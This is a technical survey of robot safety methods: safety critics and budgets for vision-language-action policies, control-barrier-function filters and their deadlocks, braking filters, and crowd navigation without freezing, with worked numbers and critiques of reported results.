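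A safety margin ℓ(s) is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a robot driving towards a wall, the margin might be its distance from the wall. At half a metre the margin is positive, but a robot moving at 2 m/s with brakes that decelerate it at 2.5 m/s² needs 0.8 metres to stop, so a collision is already certain if it can't steer. At 1 m/s it needs only 0.2 metres and can stop in time.

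The reachability value captures this difference by taking the worst margin that lies ahead if the robot acts as safely as it can. ShieldVLA trains a network, called a safety critic, to estimate it for each state and action:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ℓ(s), E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]}

Here s′ is the next state and a′ the next action. A CMDP adds up costs, whereas this formula takes a minimum, so a long safe stretch can't make up for one collision.

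The critic then determines which objective the policy trains on. Where Q is above a threshold δ, the robot counts as safe and the policy trains on task reward alone. Where Q is at or below δ, the policy trains only to raise Q and return the robot to safety. A multiplier similar to λ sets the strength of this safety training and has no effect where Q is above δ.

The critic needs a margin for every camera image, but the images were unlabelled. Tayal and Nambi had a vision-language model rate each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room is left to manoeuvre. They calibrated the ratings using only whether anything unsafe had happened in the run. The resulting labels are poor. In the household object-finding task, an unsafe image got a worse rating than a safe one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

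The policies nevertheless did better than SafeVLA in all five simulated environments. The paper reports 57% lower safety cost on average, but the reductions in its results average about 47%. It also reports a 0.13 higher success rate, but this is the safe success rate, which explains why SafeVLA scores only 59% in object finding here, compared with 86.5% in the SafeVLA paper.

The comparison is reasonably fair. Both methods started from the same policies and had the same amount of training, though ShieldVLA also had the ratings. A test with a simulated wheeled robot among obstacles helps separate the effect of the gate:

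| Training method | Safe success | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 34% | 14.6 |
| Critic used as a penalty everywhere | 33% | 7.8 |
| Critic used as a gate | 54% | 6.9 |
| Gate, with the critic trained on collisions only | 31% | 2.8 |

The penalty and the gate used the same critic and ratings. Their costs are similar, but safe success is 21 points higher with the gate, which looks like a real shift of the trade-off curve. The last row looks more like paralysis, since the cost is very low and the robot seldom reaches its goal safely. Tayal and Nambi attribute this to training the critic only on collisions. Such a critic can't estimate how near a collision is, so the gate closes too early and keeps the robot out of safe areas.

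These results don't include waiting times, so we can't check whether the robots in the last row were standing still. In one of the five environments, standing still was impossible because the simulated car always drives at the same speed. There, raising δ from 0 to 0.05 reduced the cost from 4.24 to 0.82 and increased safe success from 42% to 46%. Raising δ further to 0.15 reduced the cost to 0.08 but lowered safe success to 41%. ShieldVLA has not run on a real robot.

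### Practising in predicted video

All of these methods learn from violations, so the robot has to commit some. Li and colleagues note that unsafe exploration by a robot has physical consequences, unlike a language model's bad answers. SafeVLA and ShieldVLA avoid these consequences by training in a simulator. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead trains the policy inside a video model, which predicts the next eight images from the current image and the arm's next eight actions.

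The video model learned from 1,500 simulated runs for each group of four tasks, and half of the runs included collisions. One network predicts from the generated images whether the task has succeeded. Another uses the video model's internal state and the planned actions to estimate how likely the arm is to touch an obstacle at each step. The policy makes 16 attempts inside the video model from the same starting point. Training makes the attempts with better scores more likely, after subtracting λ times each attempt's relative safety cost from its score.

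The safety cost of an attempt is the average risk over its 16 riskiest steps. Suppose an arm has a 90% chance of contact at each of 16 steps in a 240-step attempt and no chance at the others. Its cost is 0.9, well over SafeDojo's budget of 0.2, whereas an average over all 240 steps would be 0.06 and within the budget. Using only the riskiest steps prevents a long safe stretch from lowering the cost of a short dangerous one. However, the budget applies to the average cost across attempts, so a policy could meet it even if one attempt in five were certain to end in contact.

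SafeDojo adjusts its penalty weight λ during training, but someone still has to find a good starting value by trial and error, much as with a fixed penalty. Training lasts only 20 to 100 policy updates, and an overrun of 0.1 raises λ by just 0.005 per update, so in a short run λ ends near where it started. On one task, safe success was 38% with a starting λ of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6.

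*SafeDojo* reports a safe success rate of 53.25% in simulation, against 45% for SafeVLA, when obstacles stood near the target object. With obstacles in new positions along the arm's path, the rates were nearly equal, at 49.62% and 49.50%. All methods started from the same policy and had the same number of updates. However, SafeDojo trained a separate policy for each task, and at least one of the other methods did not.

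Unlike the papers on SafeVLA and ShieldVLA, *SafeDojo* reports a measure of time, the average number of steps per run. With obstacles near the target, the average is 269 for SafeDojo and 295 for SafeVLA, which the paper takes as a sign that its policy is not overly cautious. But the average includes failed runs, which seem to last 300 steps on the shorter tasks. If so, successful runs took about as long with both methods, averaging about 147, 139 and 201 steps for SafeDojo and 146, 141 and 208 for SafeVLA in the three groups of shorter tasks. SafeDojo's lower average on these tasks then comes mostly from failing less often. On the long tasks, the time limit seems to have differed between methods, since one method that failed every run of a task averaged exactly 500 steps, while SafeVLA averaged up to 584.

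SafeDojo has the best evidence from real robots. On five tasks with a box in the way, Franka arms completed 70% of 50 trials without touching it, compared with 36% for SafeVLA. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the box didn't move, and an arm working beside a person would also have to decide when to wait. The results also don't include how long the arms took.

### What a trained constraint guarantees

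*VLSA* (2025) criticises reinforcement learning for treating safety as a soft goal and providing no explicit mechanism to enforce limits while the robot runs. SafeVLA's tests support this. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours, lighting or materials in the object-finding task, the average number of violations per run rose to between 2.5 and 3.2, above the budget of about 2.3. Training had finished, so λ could no longer rise in response. Tayal and Nambi describe their safety claims as empirical, not formal, and *SafeDojo* states that meeting the budget in imagined runs does not establish that a deployed robot meets it.

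The best reply is that training can teach an arm to reach around a vase, whereas a run-time check only stops the arm from hitting it. If the policy seldom outputs a dangerous movement, the check seldom interrupts, and the robot waits less. Training can also cover hazards that are hard to write as a formula, such as a stack of plates that might topple.

*SafeDojo* provides some evidence for this, because it also tested AEGIS, the run-time safety layer from *VLSA*, on a policy without the extra safety training. With obstacles near the target, adding the layer lowered safe success from 39% to 28.5%, mainly because the arm completed far fewer tasks. A rival team ran that test, and a better-tuned layer might do less harm.

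Neither point supplies the missing guarantee, and *SafeDojo* itself recommends adding run-time monitoring and human oversight. For an arm working beside people, good training can reduce how often it has to stop, but the formula for separation distance has no term for how careful the policy is.

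## Correcting the policy's actions while the robot runs

A safety filter can protect people even from a policy that has learned nothing about safety. Most filters look for the smallest change to the policy's action that keeps the robot safe, so at each time step they solve this problem:

choose u to minimise ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to a safety condition

Here u_policy is the action the policy proposes, and u is the action the robot carries out. If the proposed action already meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged.

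### How γ limits the robot's approach

The usual safety condition relies on a *control barrier function* (CBF), a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive wherever the robot is safe. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −γh

This lets h fall quickly while it is large, more slowly as it nears zero, and not at all once it gets there. (This γ is a rate per second that the engineer chooses. It has nothing to do with the discount factor γ used in training.)

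Suppose a robot is driving straight at a shelf and has to stay at least 0.3 metres away. Let h be its distance from the shelf minus 0.3 metres. If the software sets the speed v directly, h shrinks at rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ γh. When h is 0.5 metres, the robot may approach at up to 0.5 m/s if γ is 1 and up to 2 m/s if γ is 4.

A robot that always drives as fast as the filter permits slows down gradually, and its spare distance h shrinks as h = h₀e^(−γt). Going from 1 metre of spare distance to 0.05 metres takes ln(20)/γ seconds, which is 3.0 seconds for γ = 1 and 0.75 seconds for γ = 4.

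In this idealised model, the higher γ allows more speed, and h never reaches zero at either setting. But a real robot can't change speed instantly, and it must decelerate at γ²h to follow the speed limit as it falls.

| Spare distance | Speed, γ = 1 | Braking needed | Speed, γ = 4 | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s² | 4.0 m/s | 16 m/s² |
| 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s² | 2.0 m/s | 8 m/s² |
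| 0.1 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s² | 0.4 m/s | 1.6 m/s² |

With brakes that can slow it at 2.5 m/s², as in the earlier examples, a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s can follow the limit only if γ is at most 2.5. Delay also limits γ. If the filter updates every half second, a robot at 2 m/s covers a metre between updates, twice the spare distance it had. Raising γ removes needless slowness up to the value that the brakes and delays allow, but raising it further gains speed by adding risk.

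When the robot can also move sideways, the condition limits only the part of its movement that brings it closer to the obstacle. Suppose the policy commands 1 m/s forwards and 0.3 m/s sideways, with 0.5 m to spare and γ = 1. The filter cuts the forward speed to 0.5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

### Deadlock behind a round obstacle

The safety condition doesn't include the robot's goal, so the robot can get stuck. For example, suppose a round pillar has a radius of 0.5 metres, including the robot's own width and the required clearance. The goal is 1 metre behind the pillar's centre, the robot is exactly in line with the goal and the centre, and its policy always heads straight for the goal. The whole command then points at the pillar, so the filter trims it to γh, which falls to zero as the robot approaches. The robot stays there even though the way round is clear on both sides.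 Raising γ only makes it get stuck sooner.

A robot slightly off the line gets past the pillar, but slowly. If the policy commands a speed of half the remaining distance per second, a robot that reaches the pillar's edge one degree off the line takes about 4.7 seconds to slide a quarter of the way round, and one a tenth of a degree off takes about 7 seconds. This would look like a long hesitation in a log.

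Control engineers call the sticking point an undesired equilibrium. This one is unstable because any small push frees the robot. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) explains that one unstable sticking point is the best result possible with a single round obstacle and a simple linear controller. The robot passes the pillar on the left from some starting points and on the right from others, so between the two groups there must be a starting point from which it does neither.

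Other combinations of controller and filter produce stable sticking points, which draw in robots from a whole region. The same paper tunes the controller, γ and the filter's weights together over simulated runs. In a walled area with five oval obstacles, the original settings produced three stable sticking points. After tuning, only unstable ones remained, and every simulated robot reached its goal without a collision. But these robots followed a linear formula, so the method doesn't apply directly to a neural network policy.

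*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a filter can make a system not only stick but also circle forever or drift away without limit. The paper also found stable sticking points even where the safe region is convex, with no holes or dents.

*Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) describes deadlock as a limitation of every filter that doesn't look ahead. The usual remedy is a navigation layer that plans a route around the obstacle before the filter has to act. A small random push is simpler, but *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution in Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) warns that it can break the safety constraint or worsen the robots' performance. For robots that block each other at a doorway, *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) proposes the smallest speed change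 that lets one go through first. It treats a robot as deadlocked if its command stays at zero for a few seconds before it reaches its goal.

### When no action is permitted

If a person walks towards the robot at speed v_p, the spare distance shrinks even while the robot stands still, so the condition becomes v ≤ γh − v_p. With half a metre to spare, γ = 1 and a person approaching at 1.6 m/s, the robot has to back away at 1.1 m/s or more. If it can reverse at only 0.5 m/s, no available action meets the condition. The same can happen at lower walking speeds when two people approach from opposite sides.

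*No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (2025) distinguishes these stops from deadlock, which needs a different remedy. Better route planning frees a deadlocked robot but won't make it reverse faster. The arm with the ISO-based barrier function was limited by how fast it could retreat.

The designer therefore has to decide what the robot does when the calculation has no solution, and the usual choice is an emergency stop. Stopping doesn't satisfy the condition, but no filter can keep a robot away from someone who walks faster than it can retreat. The realistic aim is for the robot to be standing still when the person reaches it, as the industrial separation rule requires.

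### Corrections outside the training data

A learned policy, unlike a controller that simply heads for its goal, may be unable to continue from wherever the filter has pushed the robot. Its demonstrations cover a limited set of positions, and a correction can move the arm to a place where the camera images are unlike any in the training data. *VLSA* reports arms that cleared an obstacle by rising higher than they had in training, then behaved erratically and never resumed the task.

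The *path-consistent* filter that Römer and colleagues introduced in November 2025 avoids this by changing the arm's speed but not its path. It first turns each action chunk into a timed movement through the chunk's positions, whereas SARA shield accepts only one target position at a time. Then, up to a thousand times a second, it runs the same kind of check as SARA shield on the next small step. If the step fails, the arm brakes along its path.

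The policy receives camera images and joint angles but not the arm's speed. Römer and colleagues left speed out so that slowing or stopping the arm would not by itself put the policy in an unfamiliar situation. This also removes one of the inputs that contribute to the inertia problem.

The tests of the filter used a real arm, with 50 demonstrations per task and 30 trials per setting. In the sorting task, the arm put red blocks in a box while a person took green ones, and the arm had to stay still whenever contact was possible. The other two tasks allowed gentle contact. In the measured feeding trials, a printed face with a cut-out mouth stood in for a person.

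| Task and policy | Success, no filter | Success, filter | Time in violation, no filter | Time in violation, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% | 0% |
| Taking a block from a hand, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% | 0% |
| Taking a block from a hand, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% | 0% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% | 0% |

Success differed by at most one trial, so braking along the path seems to reduce success very little on these tasks. A CBF-based filter, which could push the arm off its path, succeeded in only 13 of 30 sorting trials (43%), compared with 24 for the path-consistent filter. Recorded arm positions show that the CBF-based filter often drove the arm out of the region covered by the demonstrations. Successful runs took an average of 35.8 seconds with the CBF and 32.6 with the path-consistent filter, but times varied so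 much that this gap may be due to chance.

The gap was even wider in simulation, where average success was 4% with the CBF and 69% with the path-consistent filter when both had to avoid contact. (The paper's headline gain of 68 points uses the version that permits gentle contact, which reached 72%.) With its filter switched off, the same arm succeeded 70% of the time, so the braking itself again barely reduced success. An ordinary controller without the path calculation reached 91%. The calculation requires converting the policy's commands to joint angles, and Römer and colleagues think small errors in that conversion hurt performance on the most precise task.

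Timing the path can also make the robot faster. With nobody in the workspace, sorting took 21.7 seconds with the filter and 25.2 seconds when the arm received the policy's actions at a fixed rate.

Both filters had to meet the same no-contact rule, so this looks like a real shift of the trade-off curve, at least where the obstacle soon moves away. If someone leaves a toolbox in the path of an arm that can only brake, the arm will wait until somebody removes it. Römer and colleagues designed their filter for moving obstacles and left fixed ones to later work.

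### Demonstrating more than one way round

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, take the opposite approach, letting the filter push the arm off its path and preparing the policy for where the arm might end up. Some of their demonstrations reach the goal along a curve, or from further left or right, instead of repeating the same direct movement. The total number of demonstrations stays the same, and operators don't have to run the filter or place obstacles while recording. If the hazard is known in advance, they can instead record ways of passing above it, to its left and to its right.

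A short proof shows that mixing in any share of varied demonstrations brings the training data closer to the situations the filter will cause, provided the varied demonstrations resemble those situations more closely than the usual demonstrations do. An engineer can't check this condition beforehand because the situations depend on the policy, the filter and the room.

On a real arm with obstacles blocking the direct path, the safe success rate rose from 0% for the nominal policies to 90% in the best case. Path-consistent braking would have left the arm stopped in front of these obstacles. Varied demonstrations also consistently gave better results than the usual ones on both VLAs tested.

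### Working out what to avoid

A filter needs the obstacles' positions, but a VLA outputs only actions. AEGIS, the constraint layer in *VLSA*, gets this information from other models. A vision-language model takes the scene and the instruction and names the most critical obstacle, such as a red milk carton. An object detector finds it in the image, and depth cameras measure its shape. The system encloses the obstacle in one ellipsoid and the gripper in another, takes the distance between them as h, and applies the CBF condition with γ = 10. At that setting, the gripper may still approach at up to 0.5 m/s when the ellipsoids are 5 centimetres apart. The correction takes 0.356 milliseconds, under 2% of each control cycle.

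In 1,600 simulated runs with everyday objects in the way, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free runs from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, because without AEGIS the arm often knocked obstacles over and hid its target. But on the longest tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%, and the average run grew from about 421 time steps to 455.

These figures count safety and success separately, so the share of runs that achieved both could be anywhere from 36% to 67.5%. That makes it hard to say how useful the protected arm was. *SafeDojo* ran the layer on a policy of its own, and the layer reduced the safe success rate.

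The vision-language model is also slow, so AEGIS runs it only at the start of a run. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with KNOWS, a filter that takes part of its information from inside the VLA. Transformer networks contain many attention heads, which weight different parts of the input. One head in π0.5 reliably gives most weight to the object the arm is about to approach. KNOWS reads this head as the robot runs, exempts that object, and treats everything else as an obstacle. A small image model tracks the objects as they move. The additions take 49 milliseconds per step, just within the 50 available at 20 steps per second.

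Park and colleagues compared KNOWS with a stand-in for AEGIS that received the obstacle's true position at the start of each run but never updated it. The table shows results averaged across their four groups of simulated tasks. The moving obstacles travelled for 1.5 seconds and then stopped.

| Obstacle | Filter | Runs with a collision | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still, near the target | None | 88% | 12% |
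| | Position fixed at start | 18% | 63% |
| | KNOWS | 24% | 60% |
| Still, in the arm's path | None | 77% | 20% |
| | Position fixed at start | 24% | 56% |
| | KNOWS | 31% | 54% |
| Moving | None | 76% | 21% |
| | Position fixed at start | 71% | 26% |
| | KNOWS | 27% | 56% |

With still obstacles, KNOWS does slightly worse, which is acceptable given that it doesn't have the true position. With moving obstacles, it more than doubles the safe success rate, and a filter that uses an old position does almost as badly as no filter. Because people move, a system that identifies obstacles only once does little to protect them.

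KNOWS could also cause needless waits. When the attention head doesn't clearly single out one object, the filter treats the whole scene as obstacles, including the object the arm should pick up. If no permitted action exists, the filter stops the arm. Park and colleagues don't report how often the filter did either or how long the arm waited.

### Correcting a chunk while the model generates it

The filters so far correct an action after the policy has produced it. *Learning Safe Flow Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles*, from October 2026, corrects the action while the policy is still generating it. A flow-matching policy starts from a random action chunk and improves it over several updates. After each update, the safeguard runs a collision checker on the new arm positions. The checker returns only yes or no, so the safeguard tests points along the update and cuts it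 short just before the first forbidden one. The safeguard makes the same corrections during training, so the policy learns to work with them.

The safeguard needs a starting chunk that is already allowed, so it draws random arm positions close to the current one. To isolate the effect of this change, the paper also tested π0.5 with nearby starting positions and no safeguard.

| Version of π0.5 | Successful trials | Safe time steps | Time per chunk |
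|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 13 of 30 | 78.25% | 0.071 s |
| Nearby start, no safeguard | 0 of 30 | 94.12% | 0.076 s |
| Nearby start, safeguard, no learning from the boundary | 8 of 30 | 100% | 1.808 s |
| Nearby start, full safeguard | 11 of 30 | 100% | 1.345 s |

The second version was safer per time step than the unmodified policy but completed no tasks. The arm may never have reached the obstacle, which would explain both results, but the paper doesn't describe what the arm did.

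With the full safeguard, the arm succeeded in 11 trials from the same kind of starting chunk, a difference too large to be chance. The gap between 8 and 11 could easily be chance, though the paper attributes it to a training signal that indicates which way the forbidden boundary faces.

Like path-consistent braking, the safeguard can shorten a movement but can't route it around an obstacle. The test obstacle was a stationary bottle, but 1.3 seconds per chunk is a long time when a person is walking past.

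### Smoother corrections for a human driver

A filter can also correct a person's commands. The Princeton-led study *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested one with 83 people in a car-racing simulator. Leaving the track or hitting another car counted as failure.

As in ShieldVLA, a neural network estimates the worst safety margin that still lies ahead, written V(x) for the car's current state and Q(x, u) if the car first takes action u. A conventional *last-resort filter* leaves the driver alone until V reaches zero, then takes over completely. The *human-centred filter* instead requires

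Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x)

and picks the permitted action closest to the driver's own. With γ at 0.9, for example, each step may use up at most a tenth of the remaining margin. The permitted loss shrinks as the car nears the edge of what is safe, so corrections begin early and stay small. (Here γ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value is more cautious, the reverse of the γ in the basic condition.) Arrows on the screen show the driver how the filter is changing the steering and pedals.

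Everyone first drove for five minutes without help. For the next ten minutes, 29 people had the human-centred filter, 29 had the last-resort filter and 25 had none. All knew only that they might get AI assistance. Both filters used the same neural network, so they differed only in how they intervened.

The human-centred filter intervened during 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter. But its average change to the controls was smaller, at 0.184 compared with 0.305, where each control ranges from −1 to 1. Drivers preferred the human-centred filter, even though ranking the two by intervention rate alone would have put it second.

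People with the human-centred filter left the track less often and had fewer failures overall than those without help. Collisions with other cars did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither safety measure differed significantly between the two filters. The filters differed most clearly in how the drive felt. People with the human-centred filter reported a stronger sense of control and a smoother drive than those with the last-resort filter, and were more satisfied than both other groups.

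Oh and colleagues conclude that their filter doesn't compromise the driver's sense of control compared with no filter, but the evidence for this is weaker. The unassisted group gave the highest average scores for control and smoothness. The difference wasn't significant, but with 25 to 29 people per group, it may still be real. Oh and colleagues also warn that drivers may come to rely on the filter and learn less themselves.

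Early, gentle corrections may not suit a learned policy as well as they suit a person. A driver adapts to them, but a policy that receives them 30% of the time may spend more of its run in states unlike those in its training data. The study did not test this.

### Which guarantees depend on perfect perception

A proof that h stays above zero applies to the h that the software calculates. If a camera overestimates distances by 0.1 metres, the calculated h can stay positive while the true h falls to −0.1 metres. An installer who knows that the error never exceeds 0.1 metres can subtract that amount from the calculated h. In the shelf example, this lowers the permitted speed by 0.1 m/s if γ is 1 and by 0.4 m/s if γ is 4. Subtracting a margin does not protect against an obstacle that the system has failed to detect.

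| Filter | What it guarantees | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues | The arm stays within its contact rule | Sensing errors and delays stay within known bounds, people stay within assumed speed and acceleration limits, and the arm follows its path closely |
| *VLSA* | The gripper doesn't hit the obstacle | The system picks the right obstacle and encloses all of it |
| Park and colleagues | Nothing formal, only a "practical safety margin" | |
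| Flow-matching safeguard | Every arm position in the final chunk passes the collision check | The checker has the true scene, which the simulator supplied, and the scene doesn't change |
| Oh and colleagues | Nothing, unless someone verifies the network | The network's estimate of V is valid |

Only the first of these guarantees explicitly allows for sensing errors, and it requires a bound on them. In the AEGIS experiments, the main cause of the remaining collisions was faulty obstacle detection, which misidentified objects, put them in the wrong place or underestimated their size.

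Filters that follow instructions in ordinary language must also interpret those instructions correctly. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a filter that accepts rules such as avoiding certain objects, so a user can change the rule without retraining the filter. It reduced violations and partly generalized to rules that were not used in training. To distinguish perception errors from filtering errors, they also built a version that receives the true positions of everything in the scene.

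Giving a safety filter the true positions of obstacles doesn't prevent every collision. The stand-in for AEGIS was given the true positions of stationary obstacles, and the arm still hit something in 18% to 24% of runs. Its filter protected only the gripper, so the arm's elbow could hit a carton that the gripper had avoided.

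## Moving among people without freezing

A mobile robot in a busy corridor may stop or make needless evasive movements because no way forward looks safe enough, even while people walk through the same corridor without trouble. This is called the freezing robot problem. Trautman and Krause (2010) argue in *Unfreezing the Robot* that better predictions of each person's path won't solve it, because people get through crowds by making room for each other.

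### Why better predictions are not enough

Uncertainty about where a walking person will be grows the further ahead a planner predicts. Suppose its estimate of someone's sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.25 m/s, and it avoids anywhere within two standard deviations of their predicted position. One second ahead, the forbidden strip reaches half a metre to each side. Four seconds ahead it reaches two metres, so one person blocks a corridor four metres wide. Many engineers therefore tried to reduce the uncertainty by modelling walking better or capping how much the uncertainty could grow in the calculation.

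*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows why planning around people's predicted paths works only when the crowd is sparse. Even with exact predictions, the planner has to fit the robot into whatever floor space those paths leave free, and each extra person leaves less. If three people walking abreast fill a corridor, a robot that treats their paths as fixed has to stop, turn back or squeeze along the wall, even though they would probably make room for anyone coming the other way.

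The argument holds only if those paths stay the same whatever the robot does, so it does not apply to predictions that include how people respond to the robot.

### Predicting the robot and the people together

*Joint prediction* treats the robot as one more walker and estimates how likely each combination of paths is. It starts from how likely each path is by itself, given the walker's past movement and destination. It then multiplies these likelihoods by a factor for every pair of walkers at every moment:

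1 − α·exp(−d²/2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets the distance they normally keep, and α, just below 1, sets how strongly closeness lowers the factor. The factor is near 0 if they would collide and near 1 if they are far apart. The robot takes the next step of its path in the most likely combination of paths, then repeats the calculation with new observations.

Suppose a robot and a person are heading straight at each other. Let α be 0.99 and h be 0.5 metres, and let sideways swerves have a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. The table covers only the moment when the two pass.

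| Combination | Likelihood of the swerves | Distance factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go straight on | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Robot moves 1 m aside, person goes straight on | 0.044 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Each moves 0.5 m aside | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.18 |

The likelihoods are relative to going straight on. Sharing the swerve is almost five times as likely as leaving it all to the robot, because two small swerves are less unusual than one large one. A planner that predicts the person separately can choose only from the first two rows.

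*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of joint prediction in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months, the team completed 488 six-metre runs among customers who had not been told how to behave. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other, an operator stopped it and the run counted as unsafe.

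A planner that predicted each person's movement separately was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, while one that predicted movements jointly was unsafe in 19% of 108. Both planners used information about where customers usually headed, such as the pizza counter. Without that information, the joint planner was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs, so most of the improvement seems to come from modelling cooperation through joint prediction. The planner that predicted people separately tended to move the robot slowly along the walls to find free floor, but the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to do this safely.

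A simpler planner drove straight ahead and slowed for anyone in the way. It was always safe by design, but it stopped moving forward when the crowd was denser than about 0.55 people per square metre. At most densities, the robot with joint prediction was nearly as quick as one that a person steered remotely. Joint prediction seems to have improved the trade-off between safety and responsiveness, but only up to a point, since it also failed consistently above 0.8 people per square metre. The operator stayed within a few metres of the robot throughout, which may have made customers more careful around it.

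### When people do not make way

Even when a joint prediction is reasonable, it can steer a robot towards someone who doesn't make room because they haven't seen it. In the cafeteria, customers hardly noticed the original robot, a low base with a laptop and a camera, so the researchers had to give it a body about the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

Trautman rejects a more aggressive method, which picks a path for the robot and then predicts that everyone will adapt to it. This in effect assumes the robot controls the crowd, and Trautman expects it to make the robot obnoxious and potentially dangerous. Joint prediction doesn't give the robot that priority. As an unyielding person gets closer, the combinations of paths in which that person swerves become less likely, so the robot does more of the avoiding.

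This correction may come too late. With the reaction time of 0.15 seconds and the braking of 2.5 m/s² used in earlier examples, a robot moving at 1 m/s needs 0.55 seconds to stop and covers 0.35 metres. Someone walking towards it at 1.3 m/s covers another 0.72 metres in that time. The robot therefore has to begin stopping while they are still more than a metre apart, possibly before the person would have stepped aside. A safety filter can enforce that distance whatever the planner predicts, but it will then sometimes stop the robot when the person would have moved in time.

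Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds*, try to predict which pedestrians will cooperate. A neural network classifies each pedestrian from their recent movement, and the robot keeps a wider margin from those it classifies as uncooperative. They report half as many collisions as the best earlier methods and timeouts in 0.8% of runs. However, the network learned from simulated pedestrians, using correct labels supplied by the simulator. Such labels aren't available for real pedestrians, some of whom stop cooperating when something distracts them, such as a phone call.

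*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) is an early remedy that does not rely on cooperation. It predicts where approaching pedestrians will shortly be and draws a zone around those positions. The robot turns by the smallest angle that avoids the zone and passes behind people where it can. In one simulated test, a pedestrian walked up to the robot from three metres away and stopped in front of it. Three earlier methods froze every time, while Frozone never froze.

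That test involved one person, and a robot needs free space to steer around a group early. Above one person per square metre, the system switches to an ordinary learned policy. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot eliminate freezing without human cooperation.

A crowd can also stop a robot by hiding the walls and corners it uses to work out where it is, a problem that neither better predictions of people nor a looser safety rule would solve. In *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018), the lost robot heads for a nearby spot with distinctive corners, finds its position on the map again, and then continues.

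### Training for denser crowds

A robot can also learn by trial and error how gaps in a crowd open and close, without a hand-written formula. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (March 2026), Zhang and colleagues trained a policy in a simulated square, three metres on each side, with 11 to 16 pedestrians. They tested it with up to 21 pedestrians, or 2.33 per square metre, and ran 500 episodes at each crowd size.

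They compared it with ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), a standard geometric planner. For each nearby pedestrian, ORCA rules out the velocities that would soon lead to a collision, assuming the pedestrian will do half of the avoiding. The robot then takes the permitted velocity closest to its preferred velocity. In a dense crowd, there may be no permitted velocity left.

In simulation with 11 pedestrians, the learned policy and ORCA did about equally well, with safe success rates of 96.2% and 95.2%. With 21, the learned policy's rate was 86.4%, compared with 74.8% for ORCA, even though ORCA received everyone's exact position and velocity. The learned policy's freezing rate stayed below 1%. It also reached its goal in over 98% of episodes, so in most of the 13.6% that were not safe successes, the robot arrived but hit someone on the way.

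Zhang and colleagues' method includes a penalty for coming close to people. It adds up a value for each person within certain distances of the robot, which loses reward when the total rises and regains it when the total falls. In an evenly spread crowd, about 3.8 people stand within a metre of the robot at the lowest density tested and 7.3 at the highest. Moving into the denser crowd would therefore bring almost twice the penalty, even if the robot came no closer to anyone. At some point the penalty would outweigh the reward for progress, and the robot would do best by staying out of the crowd. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues multiply the penalty by a factor that falls as the number of people nearby rises.

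With 21 pedestrians, the safe success rate was 79.6% without the penalty, 80.4% with an unscaled penalty and 86.4% with the scaled one. The unscaled result varied by about seven points across five random seeds, so some of the gap may be chance. This comparison also doesn't include freezing rates, so it doesn't directly show that scaling prevents freezing. Scaling also reduces the penalty for passing close to people where crowds are densest. People in a packed room accept less space from each other, but they may not accept it from a robot.

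Such a policy can also fail suddenly outside its training conditions. The network has a fixed number of input slots for pedestrians, and Zhang and colleagues normally use them only for the nearest few. When they filled a slot for every pedestrian in another test, safe success was 94.8% with 15 pedestrians but 25.4% with 17, one more than in any training episode. An operator who has tested a robot up to its usual crowd size can't assume it will cope with a slightly larger one.

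### A crowd that walks into stopped robots

A robot can have a low freezing rate because it has learned not to wait. In *TASC*, Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated service robot to cross a room ten metres square with up to ten pedestrians. They tested it in 10,000 episodes at each of three crowd sizes, and it ran out of time in less than 0.5% of them. But it hit a pedestrian in 4.5% of episodes with five people and in 17.4% with ten.

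The rewards partly explain this. The robot lost 50 points for a timeout, the same as for a collision, and earned reward for driving forward. Malmir and colleagues say this discouraged waiting, much as the timeout penalty did for the robot at the crowded doorway in an earlier example.

The robot had another reason not to wait, because the pedestrians in Malmir and colleagues' simulation steer around a robot they can see but never slow down for it. In 78% of the collisions with ten pedestrians, the pedestrian was approaching faster than the robot, and in 38% the robot was moving at less than 0.2 m/s. To check this, Malmir and colleagues added a rule that stops the robot's forward movement when the estimated time to a collision falls below a threshold. The table shows the results with ten pedestrians.

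| Stop when a collision is closer than | Success | Hit a pedestrian | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
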